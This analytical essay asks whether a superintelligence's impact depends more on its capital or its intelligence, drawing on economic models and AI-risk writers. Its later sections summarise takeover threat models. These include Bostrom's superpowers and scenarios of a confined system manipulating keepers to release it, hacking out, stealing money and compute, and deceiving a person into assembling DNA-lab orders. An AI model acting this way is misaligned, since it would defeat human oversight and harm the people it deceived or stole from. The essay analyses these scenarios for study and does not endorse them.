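# Does a superintelligence's impact depend more on its capital than on its intelligence?

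## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The claim is that what such a system could do in the world depends mainly on the resources it starts with or accumulates, and only secondarily on how intelligent it is. If so, a system that controlled a thousand factories would change more than a more intelligent one with no money, no machines and very little computing time.

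Capital means money and productive assets that an agent can direct: computers, energy, factories, robots, land and financial claims. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* opens with a note correcting readers who took the word to mean only money. An AI system's initial endowment is whatever it can direct at the start, before it has earned or taken anything. Impact is the size of the change an agent can bring about in a given time, good or bad, so curing a disease and crashing a power grid both count. Intelligence is the quality of an agent's reasoning, learning and planning, considered apart from the results it obtains.

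The claim has no standard form. Readers have to piece it together from several authors, most of whom had in mind human owners who hold shares, land or data centres once machines do most of the work. There are a few exceptions. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) models an economy in which capital owned by humans is counted separately from capital owned by AI systems. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, allow for an economy partly controlled by autonomous AI, and observe that inequality among a country's own people is the same whether foreigners or an AI take the gains. Arguments about human owners only partly apply to an AI owner, because an AI system, unlike a human shareholder, could make itself more intelligent by spending its earnings on computing power.

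### Three readings

The claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

On the marginal reading, the claim is that at a given moment, a little more capital would add more to a superintelligence's impact than a little more intelligence would. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of an air force in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little once the planes run out. Amodei proposed asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning what else a very intelligent system needs and which of those things runs short first. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives more everyday examples. A crane operator needs real skill, but the crane limits how much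 the operator can lift in a day, and an assembly-line worker can't work faster than the line moves.

Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* applies this idea to whole economies. It argues that growth today is limited by how intelligence interacts with the material world, not by a shortage of cognitive ability. This supports only half of the marginal reading. If intelligence is not the scarce input, capital may be, but so may permission, trust or waiting time.

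On the growth reading, the claim is that a larger starting stake matters more over the years than a better mind, because whoever begins with more stays ahead. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* raises a version of this for human owners. It suggests that the arrival of machine intelligence could bring a "substantial crystallization of influence" in which shares of capital determine shares of influence for a long time afterwards. He calls this plausible but very far from certain. The opposing possibility is bootstrapping, which means growing from a small stake to large resources by reinvesting the gains from each step. Suppose one investor starts with one million dollars and doubles it every year, while a rival starts with one billion and earns 10 per cent a year. The first investor overtakes the rival during the twelfth year, so the rival is still richer after five years but not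 after fifteen. The growth reading is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies a time horizon and how fast intelligence can make a stake grow.

The claim could therefore be true of a system on the marginal reading and false on the growth reading. Lack of capital might hold the system back every day, even while it acquired capital faster than anyone else. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, makes a similar distinction. Different kinds of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks they can do as they stand, but may have the same "indirect reach", since each kind could eventually build the others.

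The policy reading is that, for anyone trying to limit what an AI system does, the resources it is allowed to hold matter more than its ability. This could be true even if the marginal reading is false, because regulators can count bank balances and servers but have no comparable way to measure reasoning. It could also be false while the marginal reading is true, if limits on holdings fail in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that operators may widen a system's role after deployment and that some systems may obtain further resources themselves, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of what the limits will be later.

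### Why capital and intelligence resist comparison

Saying that one input matters more than another requires a common measure. Capital can be roughly measured in money, but intelligence has no such measure, and it is not clear what doubling it would mean. *Superintelligence 5* distinguishes systems that think faster, systems made of many smaller minds working together, and systems that think better, then compares them on the task of finding a fact on the internet. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. According to the post, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking by a given factor.

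Results are also not proportional to ability. Second Thoughts describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers at which such differences multiply. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing new AI.

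Using percentages doesn't solve the problem of the missing unit, because a percentage change in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. An elasticity is the percentage change in an outcome when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed, so it isn't expressed in dollars or test scores. Suppose one laboratory scores systems by a number and another by the square of that number. Both rank every system in the same order, but the second will report an elasticity of impact to intelligence half as large as the first. Whether capital has the higher elasticity therefore depends on the choice of scale. Claims about ceilings depend less on that choice, because if impact levels off however far intelligence rises, it levels off on any scale that preserves the order.

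One could instead ask whether an agent's next dollar achieves more when spent on intelligence or on something else. This question has a usable answer, but the answer for one year is a poor guide to the answer two years later, because prices fall at different rates. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves roughly every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

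Causation runs in both directions, too. Capital buys intelligence, since training and running an AI system take computers, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) classes computational resources as capital outright: durable goods that people use to produce other goods. Economists disagree about where to enter them. Kording and Marinescu put computers on the intelligence side of their model, as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Growiec and colleagues put computers and robots together under physical capital and leave only the software on the other side. The same data centre is thus intelligence in one model and capital in the other, and a finding that "capital decides" can come from the bookkeeping. (The definition of capital above follows Growiec and colleagues, since computers are things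 an agent can own, rent or lose.)

A system can also use its intelligence to earn capital. If it begins with nothing and makes a fortune by trading well, its later impact depends on that fortune, but its intelligence produced the fortune. Counting the initial endowment separately from later holdings handles that case, but not the case of a laboratory that spends billions of dollars to train the system, where capital bought the intelligence. Comparing existing systems won't settle much either, because the best-funded ones tend to be the most capable. A cleaner test would give one model several different budgets, then give several models the same budget. Part of this test is easy to do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that connecting a model to an outside service can let it carry out an operation it could previously only describe, without changing the model's parameters.

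Definitions can also settle the question without evidence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take up Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and suggest calling this "optimization power". If intelligence is read loosely as any ability to achieve goals, the claim about capital is false by definition. A large bank balance helps an agent achieve its goals, so it counts as a form of intelligence and leaves nothing for capital to explain separately. The clause about environments partly avoids this problem, because one can treat an agent's holdings as part of its environment and compare agents across the same range of holdings, though people who equate intelligence with power in conversation rarely do this.

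François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, if anything errs in the other direction. In remarks quoted by Noahpinion, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which eventually leaves little room for improvement. This definition is an improvement because it separates intelligence from the resources it converts, but the bound builds in diminishing returns. The two sides dispute whether a much better reasoner could still get much more out of a fixed stock of machines, so the answer should not follow from how intelligence is defined.

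### A small model of the marginal reading

Economists have a standard tool for asking how far one input can stand in for another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With one entry for capital and one for intelligence it reads

Y = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·I^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Y is output, which stands in for impact. K is capital and I is intelligence, each in units that make its starting level equal to 1. The two halves are weights, and they treat the inputs evenly. The exponent ρ (rho) can take any value below 1, and it controls how the inputs combine. Its more readable translation is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other.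 At σ = 1 exactly, ρ is zero and the formula gives way to a simpler one, the Cobb–Douglas function, which here is the square root of K times I. Kording and Marinescu use the general form, with physical production in the place of K. (Usage is loose in places: *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* gives the name "substitution elasticity" to ρ itself.)

In this example, K and I both start at 1, so Y = 1, and only intelligence (I) grows. At σ = 0.5, the exponent ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/I). Raising I to 10 gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives about 1.98. The term containing I shrinks towards zero while the term containing K stays at 0.5, so Y can't exceed 2 however large I becomes. Jones (2025) gives the same example in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the formula becomes (0.5·√K + 0.5·√I)².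 Raising I to 100 then gives 5.5 squared, or about 30, and Y has no upper limit as I grows.

| With K = 1 | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | I without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | approaches 2 |
| Output at σ = 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| Output at σ = 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |
| Elasticity to capital at σ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | approaches 1 |
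| Elasticity to capital at σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Elasticity to capital at σ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | approaches 0 |

The lower half of the table concerns the marginal reading. In this function the elasticity of output to capital is K^ρ/(K^ρ + I^ρ), and the elasticity to intelligence is 1 minus that. Suppose a system is already very intelligent but has little capital, with K = 1 and I = 100. At σ = 0.5 its elasticity to capital is about 0.99, so doubling its capital raises output by 98 per cent, while doubling its intelligence raises output by half of one per cent. At σ = 2 the elasticity to capital is about 0.09, and the same doublings raise output by about 8 per cent and 89 per cent. In this model, the marginal reading is true of a superintelligence if σ is below 1 and false if σ is above 1.

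That result assumes that the system has far more intelligence than capital and that the two inputs are weighted equally. If K were 100 and I were 1, the result would reverse, and intelligence would matter more than capital at σ = 0.5. The marginal reading looks strong for a superintelligence because a superintelligence is assumed to have a lot of one input, intelligence. The equal weighting matters less. The weights affect how much intelligence is needed before the pattern appears, but σ determines which pattern appears. With a weight of 0.2 on capital and 0.8 on intelligence, the elasticity to capital at I = 100 is still about 0.96 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.02 when σ is 2.

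The choice of a value for σ therefore determines the answer. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* models AI research with a Cobb–Douglas function, so its inputs keep the same elasticities however abundant either becomes. Growiec and colleagues assume that the inputs are complements and conclude that physical capital's share of income will rise towards 100%. This is the same result as the 0.99 in the table, because under perfect competition an input's income share equals its elasticity. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence production, so they borrow a figure of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing.

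### What the model leaves out

The model keeps the function fixed while its inputs change, but a superintelligence might well change the function. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers a precedent. Before the industrial revolution, capital was mostly farmland. Afterwards it also included factories and supply chains, which had barely existed until then, so a landowner's large K was no longer the kind that mattered. σ could change too. Kording and Marinescu note that technical progress might turn physical tasks into virtual ones, for example by replacing a laboratory test with a good enough simulation, and that this would raise substitutability over time.

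In Jones's model of research, the gain from better machines depends heavily on whether they also take over new tasks. The model divides research into many complementary tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In one example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. Making the machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25 at most. If these machines also take over a quarter of the human researchers' tasks, the limit rises to 4, and if they take over nine-tenths, it rises to 225. The budget and the strength of the bottlenecks are the same in all these cases. A model that represents intelligence as a single number I does not capture the difference between getting better at existing tasks and becoming able to do new ones.

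The worked example also leaves out time. It holds K at 1 while I multiplies, but capital is valuable when it is scarce and intelligence is abundant, so it attracts investment. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital to accumulate until it grows as fast as the cognitive input. Because the example describes a single moment, it has no bearing on the growth reading of the claim.

The function also leaves out theft and conflict, because it describes an agent turning its own inputs into output. A system that steals money uses I to raise K without producing anything, and each successful theft raises the ceiling further above 2. The outcome of a conflict depends on each side's resources relative to the other's, so a K that is ample for building things might be far too small to win. Impact also includes harm, and destruction may need far less of both inputs than construction does.

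Finally, impact may depend on more than two inputs. Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as a function of its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, its access to resources, the authority people delegate to it and its coordination with others, within a setting of institutions and controls. They attach no numbers to these inputs and do not assume that more of any one means more risk. Authority and coordination are especially hard to fit into a model with only K and I. A system that only produces text can still have a large effect if people act on what it writes. If a fund manager moves a billion dollars on its advice, the money stays on the fund's books, and the formula doesn't specify whether to count it in K.

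## The case that capital decides

The case for capital starts from compound growth. Whoever holds most of the world's productive assets gets most of what those assets produce, and can reinvest it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turns this into a simple model in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He calls the model naive and admits that history contradicts it, but argues that machine labour could make it roughly true.

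### Christiano's model of accumulation

In the model, each year's resources produce the next year's, and whoever controlled the old resources controls the new ones. If every owner reinvests everything, total resources grow while each owner's share stays the same, so someone who receives 1 per cent of the world's resources keeps 1 per cent for a very long time.

Owners who spend part of their returns fall behind those who don't. Suppose two owners have equal fortunes and both earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends enough that the fortune grows at only 3 per cent. After a century the first owner has about 87 per cent of their combined wealth. Eventually the owners who save the largest share of their returns hold nearly everything, and shares stop changing again. Skill plays no part, because all owners earn the same return and differ only in what they start with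 and how much they save.

Christiano observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. He argues that this is because people have been the most important resource, and no owner can control the next generation. Children only partly take on their parents' values. Owners die, and the managers who succeed them want slightly different things. Governments tax large fortunes or confiscate them. Most income also goes to workers as wages, so someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of world output.

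The wage effect alone would shrink a fortune's share of the world's capital. Suppose this owner has no wages and saves the same fraction of income as everyone else. The owner holds 1 per cent of existing capital but at first provides only 0.3 per cent of new capital, so the share falls to about 0.62 per cent by the time the world's capital has doubled, and to less than 0.01 per cent after ten doublings. If wages disappeared and all income went to capital, the same owner would provide 1 per cent of new capital and the share would stay at 1 per cent.

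Machine workers would remove the exception because people can own them. According to Christiano, an owner with 1 per cent of the world's resources would have about 1 per cent of its machine workers and collect their earnings. The owner could give new machines the desired values from the start, and could appoint a manager who shares those values and never dies. Christiano's answer about taxation is weaker. He thinks machines may win political representation. If they did, an owner whose values were shared by 1 per cent of machines would have no particular reason to fear redistribution. But a government that denied machines the vote could keep taxing their owners.

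### Human owners and the price of talent

L Rudolf L reaches a similar conclusion in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, starting from the point that talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded his rocket company, Blue Origin. SpaceX began two years later and had less funding for most of its history, but it still got far ahead of Blue Origin. L Rudolf L argues that this happened because exceptional people are rare, buyers without talent struggle to recognise it, and the best people often care more about their work than their pay.

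AI that could replace human labour would largely solve these problems for the buyer. Anyone with enough computing power could run a copy of the best AI researcher, and the copy would have no artistic vision or rival ambition to protect. Money would then buy results more reliably than it does now. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander restates the financial argument that if everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays about where it was when AI took over.

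This argument is about human owners, and it assumes they can all buy the best intelligence. A superintelligence that worked for one owner, or for itself, would be talent that rivals can't buy, which would put it in SpaceX's position in the rocket example. The argument therefore supports the case for capital if many people can rent a superintelligence, but much less so if only one exists.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, sets out the fullest version of the case. They take up the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate across generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. They cite a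 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the American economy does not easily replace labour.

Full automation would remove that brake. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to capital, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up in the hands of owners who

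- start out richest;
- save the most;
- take the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth;
- and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

They leave investing talent off the list because they expect AI systems to do the investing, and everyone with the same budget to get equally good advice. In a footnote, they allow that an automated trading firm with private knowledge might at first outperform others on the same budget, but they expect such knowledge to lose its value over time.

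Large investors may also earn a higher rate of return than small ones. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. If this continued, the rich would get further ahead even of poorer people who save just as patiently. They advise anyone starting with little to take unusual risks, which will probably end in ruin but offer the only chance of catching up.

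The essay is less relevant to a superintelligence's impact than its conclusion suggests. Trammell and Patel count AI systems as capital, so their result is that owners of machines would gain relative to people who work for a living. It doesn't show that factories matter more than the intelligence running them.

### An AI system as the owner

In *Dos Capital*, the AI commentator Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume humans will remain the main holders of capital. He points out that they discuss charitable trusts as a growing class of owner, but not AI systems. He argues that AI systems told to seek the best returns would get them, and so would end up with all capital if the law let them own it.

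Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) gives an early description of such an owner. A programmer combines a successful machine investor with an investment fund that runs on software rules, and the result takes in money and pays out returns without human involvement. Because no highly paid managers take a cut, it has an advantage over a hedge fund even if it picks investments no better.

An AI that owned capital could do well on most of Trammell and Patel's list. It would have no household to support, so it could reinvest nearly everything. It could follow a rule about risk without abandoning it out of fear, and Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may be able to commit to a policy more easily than people can. It would probably fall short on starting wealth, which patience makes up for very slowly. If an AI began with one millionth of the world's wealth and grew it at 5 per cent a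 year while everyone else managed 3 per cent, it would take about 720 years to own half.

Christiano's model applies to this case more easily than the other two arguments do, because he defines control by values rather than legal title. In his model, a set of values controls resources when someone is using them to serve those values. An AI system that steered a company's money towards its own ends would therefore count as an owner even if it held no shares. He also says that influence might shift largely to machines with values alien to ours.

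The case for capital also depends on the system being able to direct assets and keep the proceeds, and property rights may not survive. If the system builds a more capable successor, that successor must share its aims. Christiano assumes that owners will eventually be able to set the values of their machines, and an AI that owns capital would have to do the same for its successors.

The assumption that everyone earns the same return is the hardest to defend. It is reasonable for human owners who all use similar AI advisers, but odd for a superintelligence competing against less capable investors, because its better judgement ought to earn it higher returns. If the system in the example grew its wealth at 50 per cent a year instead of 5, it would own half the world in about 37 years, though prices would move against it long before then.

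### Why a lead can widen

If growth kept speeding up, a larger stake would pull ahead even if all owners saved equally and had equal ability. Tom Davidson makes this argument about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size as long as both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks growth could instead keep speeding up once AI and robots do both mental and physical work, because output could then buy more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

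A simple equation with this property is dY/dt = Y², where Y is output and t is time. The growth rate, (dY/dt)/Y, equals Y, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t), where Y₀ is the output at the start. Suppose a leader starts with an output of 0.6 and a follower with 0.4. At t = 1.5, the leader's output is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and the follower's is 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6.

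| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The leader's output becomes infinite shortly afterwards, at about t = 1.67. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before some limit stops it.

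Both economies follow the same path, with the follower always 0.83 units of time behind. The gap in output widens because more and more growth happens during that fixed delay. In Davidson's example, a country with a 50 per cent lead is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 per cent. If output eventually doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in those 14 years, and the leader is 128 times larger.

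A small owner that started with 0.01 and grew on its own would still have barely more than 0.01 at t = 1.6, when the leader would have grown 25-fold. But few owners grow on their own. Davidson points out that countries that trade grow together, so a country would need more than half of world output to leave all the others behind. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks AI could raise this to around 70 per cent if the country gained on the rest of the world as Britain did in the industrial revolution. Trade would help an AI system with little capital. If it could buy shares in the leading economy, its capital would grow at that economy's rate, and it would at least keep its share.

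Davidson is least certain about copying. Followers can take apart a leader's products or learn from its published results, which is easier than making the discoveries themselves. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying.

This argument also has a problem as a way to rank capital above intelligence, because Davidson's comparison gives every country the same growth constant, k. In the full formula from Forethought's essay, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), k represents how quickly an economy of a given size turns output into growth. The example above sets k to 1, but better technology or better decisions could raise it. If only the follower's k rose to 1.5, the leader's output would stay at 1.5 times the follower's indefinitely. If it rose to 2, the follower would overtake the leader, and at t = 1.2 its output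 would be 10, compared with the leader's 2.1. The comparison therefore shows how valuable a larger stake is between equally capable owners, but not how much extra ability would offset it.

Davidson's closest case to an AI owner is a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double when AI first matched people at all work. In a later note, he calls faster doubling more plausible if AI has by then greatly improved its own software. At one doubling a year, the company would need nine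 years, and in his view its monopoly might last only months or a few years.

### Material limits

Davidson's argument requires capital to keep multiplying. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay for Persuasion, the Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that physical limits will allow growth on this scale. At 10 per cent a year, he writes, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else. He also thinks that designing physical products will remain slow. Designers build something, watch it fail and change it, and in his view no amount of intelligence could simulate real materials well enough to replace those trials. Software firms grew quickly partly because they had few new physical products to make.

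The point about trials is the best support here for the marginal reading. A system with workshops and test equipment could run experiments that a system without them could only plan. But money can't shorten a trial that takes a year, even if it pays for a hundred trials at once. Better simulation could reduce the need for trials, but how much depends on the limits on replacing capital, and Fukuyama gives examples of these limits without measuring them.

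His point about resources does not clearly support either side. If land and energy ran short, those who already owned them would gain, so a large initial endowment would help. But scarcity would also stop the fast accumulation that widens a lead. Trammell and Patel doubt that this limit is close. They put payments for natural resources at about 5 per cent of world income, which under perfect competition means 1 per cent more resources would add only about 0.05 per cent to output. But they expect the share to approach 100 per cent if robots and solar panels eventually fill the planet.

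Fukuyama's example of city water suggests that intelligence has limited impact, but it doesn't support the claim that capital decides. He argues that poor cities lack clean water even though engineers know how to build the system. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. A rich AI system could compensate some of these people, but it would still need their agreement, which money can't always buy.

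### Landowners and industrialists

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners of capital have already lost out once in a similar change. Landowning aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of Europe's capital and control of its politics, when railways, canals and factories needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, though they should have come out further ahead if a large starting stake were enough.

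Factories and mines earned far higher returns than farmland, though less reliably, and an owner could build more of them. An industrialist might begin with a small loan, buy one mill, and use the profits to buy the next. Landowners could have sold their estates and invested in industry, but most of the growth came from new firms, and nobody could buy shares in all of them. Millidge sees the same problem today in index funds, which leave out most startups. Landowners also charged less than their land was worth because they knew only what it would yield in wheat. The industrialist knew what it would earn as a factory site and kept much of the difference.

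Even small losses of this kind add up. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of the value. If they captured half, ten rounds would reduce their share to about 0.1 per cent. Faster growth shortens the time between rounds. He expects AI systems to build up their own capital in this way even if humans own everything at the start.

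Millidge offers the history as an aid to intuition, without figures for what land and factories earned, and a single transition can't establish a rule. The history still counts against the growth reading, because the side with the larger initial endowment lost. It counts less against the marginal reading, because the industrialists had to acquire capital, such as mills and railways, to change the world.

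The best reply is that a landowner in 1800 couldn't own the industrialist. Christiano considers the objection that gains might go to some lucky outsider, and answers that in a machine economy such a person "is just another kind of capital you can own". Trammell and Patel argue that new fortunes displace old ones today partly because founders keep large stakes in the firms they start, and that this will end once the founders are machines that belong to someone. L Rudolf L imagines investment funds turning money directly into hundreds of startups run by AI. An owner with 1 per cent of the world's capital could then have about 1 per cent of its entrepreneurs, and the gains would no longer go to outsiders.

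This works only if the owners can control the entrepreneurs they own. Millidge notes that managers already know far more about their companies than investors do, and he expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems more intelligent than the investors. An AI founder that kept even a small part of the gains for its own purposes would reopen the leak. The reply therefore applies only when AI systems obey their human owners. A superintelligence that nobody controls would be in the industrialist's position, with little capital at first but a better idea than the existing owners of what to buy. Like the industrialist, it would still need a first stake and someone willing to sell to it.

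## The case that intelligence decides

People who think intelligence matters more accept that changing the world takes machines, money and energy. But they think a superintelligence wouldn't need to start with these resources, because a sufficiently able system could find ways to acquire them. If they are right, the growth reading of the claim about capital is false, though the marginal reading could still be true.

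### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom infers from the position of humans among animals that anything far more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful. Human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other animals, he argues, but the difference lets people pass on what they learn, and they have now accumulated enough knowledge to build spacecraft and hydrogen bombs.

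He lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking power, and says that a system good enough at one of them has a "superpower". He doesn't try to measure how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence would be, because even if somebody established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would still have no idea what it could do.

| Superpower | What a system could get with it | What it would need first |
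|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A more capable version of itself | Computing time |
| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals and overcome opponents | Information about the world |
| Social manipulation | People who act for it or release it from confinement | A way to communicate with them |
| Hacking | Other people's computers, money and infrastructure | A network connection or a flaw in its confinement |
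| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft | Laboratories, or people who have them |
| Economic productivity | Income to spend on hardware, services and influence | Customers and a way to receive payment |

The last column, which is not Bostrom's, shows why his argument requires so little starting capital. Most of the entries are forms of access, and a system might have access to a network or to people without owning anything.

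Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands". In his takeover scenario, a system on an isolated computer persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet, or breaks out. It then spreads to other machines, which gives it more computing power, and earns or steals money to hire people. He also retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system designs proteins and emails orders to commercial DNA laboratories. It then gets one person to mix the products, by payment or deception, and they form a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. Only the science in this scenario requires superhuman ability.

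The scenario requires little money because the design works without a long series of failed experiments. If Fukuyama is right that no amount of intelligence can replace physical trials, the system would need someone to pay for a laboratory.

Bostrom also defines superpowers relative to everyone else. A system has one only if its ability at the task substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time. By definition, a system with the hacking superpower can out-hack all its opponents. That definition leaves open whether a system that starts small could ever get that far. An outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes the premise that an early superintelligence has both the cognitive and the physical means to control any resource on Earth. People who think capital decides would dispute that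 it has the physical means.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, objects to the argument from human history. He points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person roughly as a person compares to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. According to the essayist Gwern in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, elephants have about 267 billion neurons and people about 86 billion, although many of an elephant's neurons are devoted to its body.

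Commenters on the reading-group post add that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but could do very little of what we can. On this view, power comes mostly from knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate. This makes the history weaker evidence about intelligence alone, but an AI system trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge.

### The threshold for an agent without opponents

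Bostrom then defines the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" as the minimum capabilities a wise singleton would need to eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. A singleton is a political structure that is internally coordinated and has no external opponents, and it is wise if it is patient and careful about threats to its survival. A wise singleton might cross the threshold with the ability to launch one spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds. Bostrom calculates that such craft, travelling at half the speed of light, could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars.

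He thinks the threshold is very low. A superintelligence could exceed it with only a screen for giving information to a human helper. Humanity already exceeds it, and may have done so 20,000 years ago with stone axes and fire. People have not colonised the galaxy because they are not united or patient enough.

But if stone axes are enough, the threshold supports the case for intelligence no more than the case for capital. Bostrom says that without competitors, how capable an agent is hardly matters once it passes the minimum, because it can acquire whatever it lacks. The threshold also has no time limit, whereas impact means change in a given time.

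His qualification about rivals is more relevant to the real world. He writes that when other agents have conflicting goals, an agent's influence also depends on how its capabilities compare with theirs, and he counts capital among those capabilities. Starting with little capital would not hold back an unopposed superintelligence forever. But if a government wanted to shut it down next month, it would have to grow before then.

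### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

How fast a system could grow depends partly on whether becoming more intelligent makes further improvement easier. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment and borrows the number k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For an AI system, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and the gain in the fiftieth round is about 117 times the initial one.

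Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- If k is below 1, progress fizzles out. One way this could happen is for performance to rise only with the logarithm of the work put in. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the return only to 3.0013.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part.
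- If k is well above 1 and returns arrive quickly, one system could pull away from everyone else.

The delay before returns arrive can matter as much as k. In the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because 0.6 per cent of them were released after a delay. Had all of them been released immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI system could get quick returns by rewriting its software or renting more servers, and Yudkowsky adds that stealing poorly defended computing power might make sense for it. Returns from a new chip factory would take much longer. A system that could improve a lot on existing computers would therefore need little capital of its own at first, while one that needed new chips could grow only as fast as someone built the factories.

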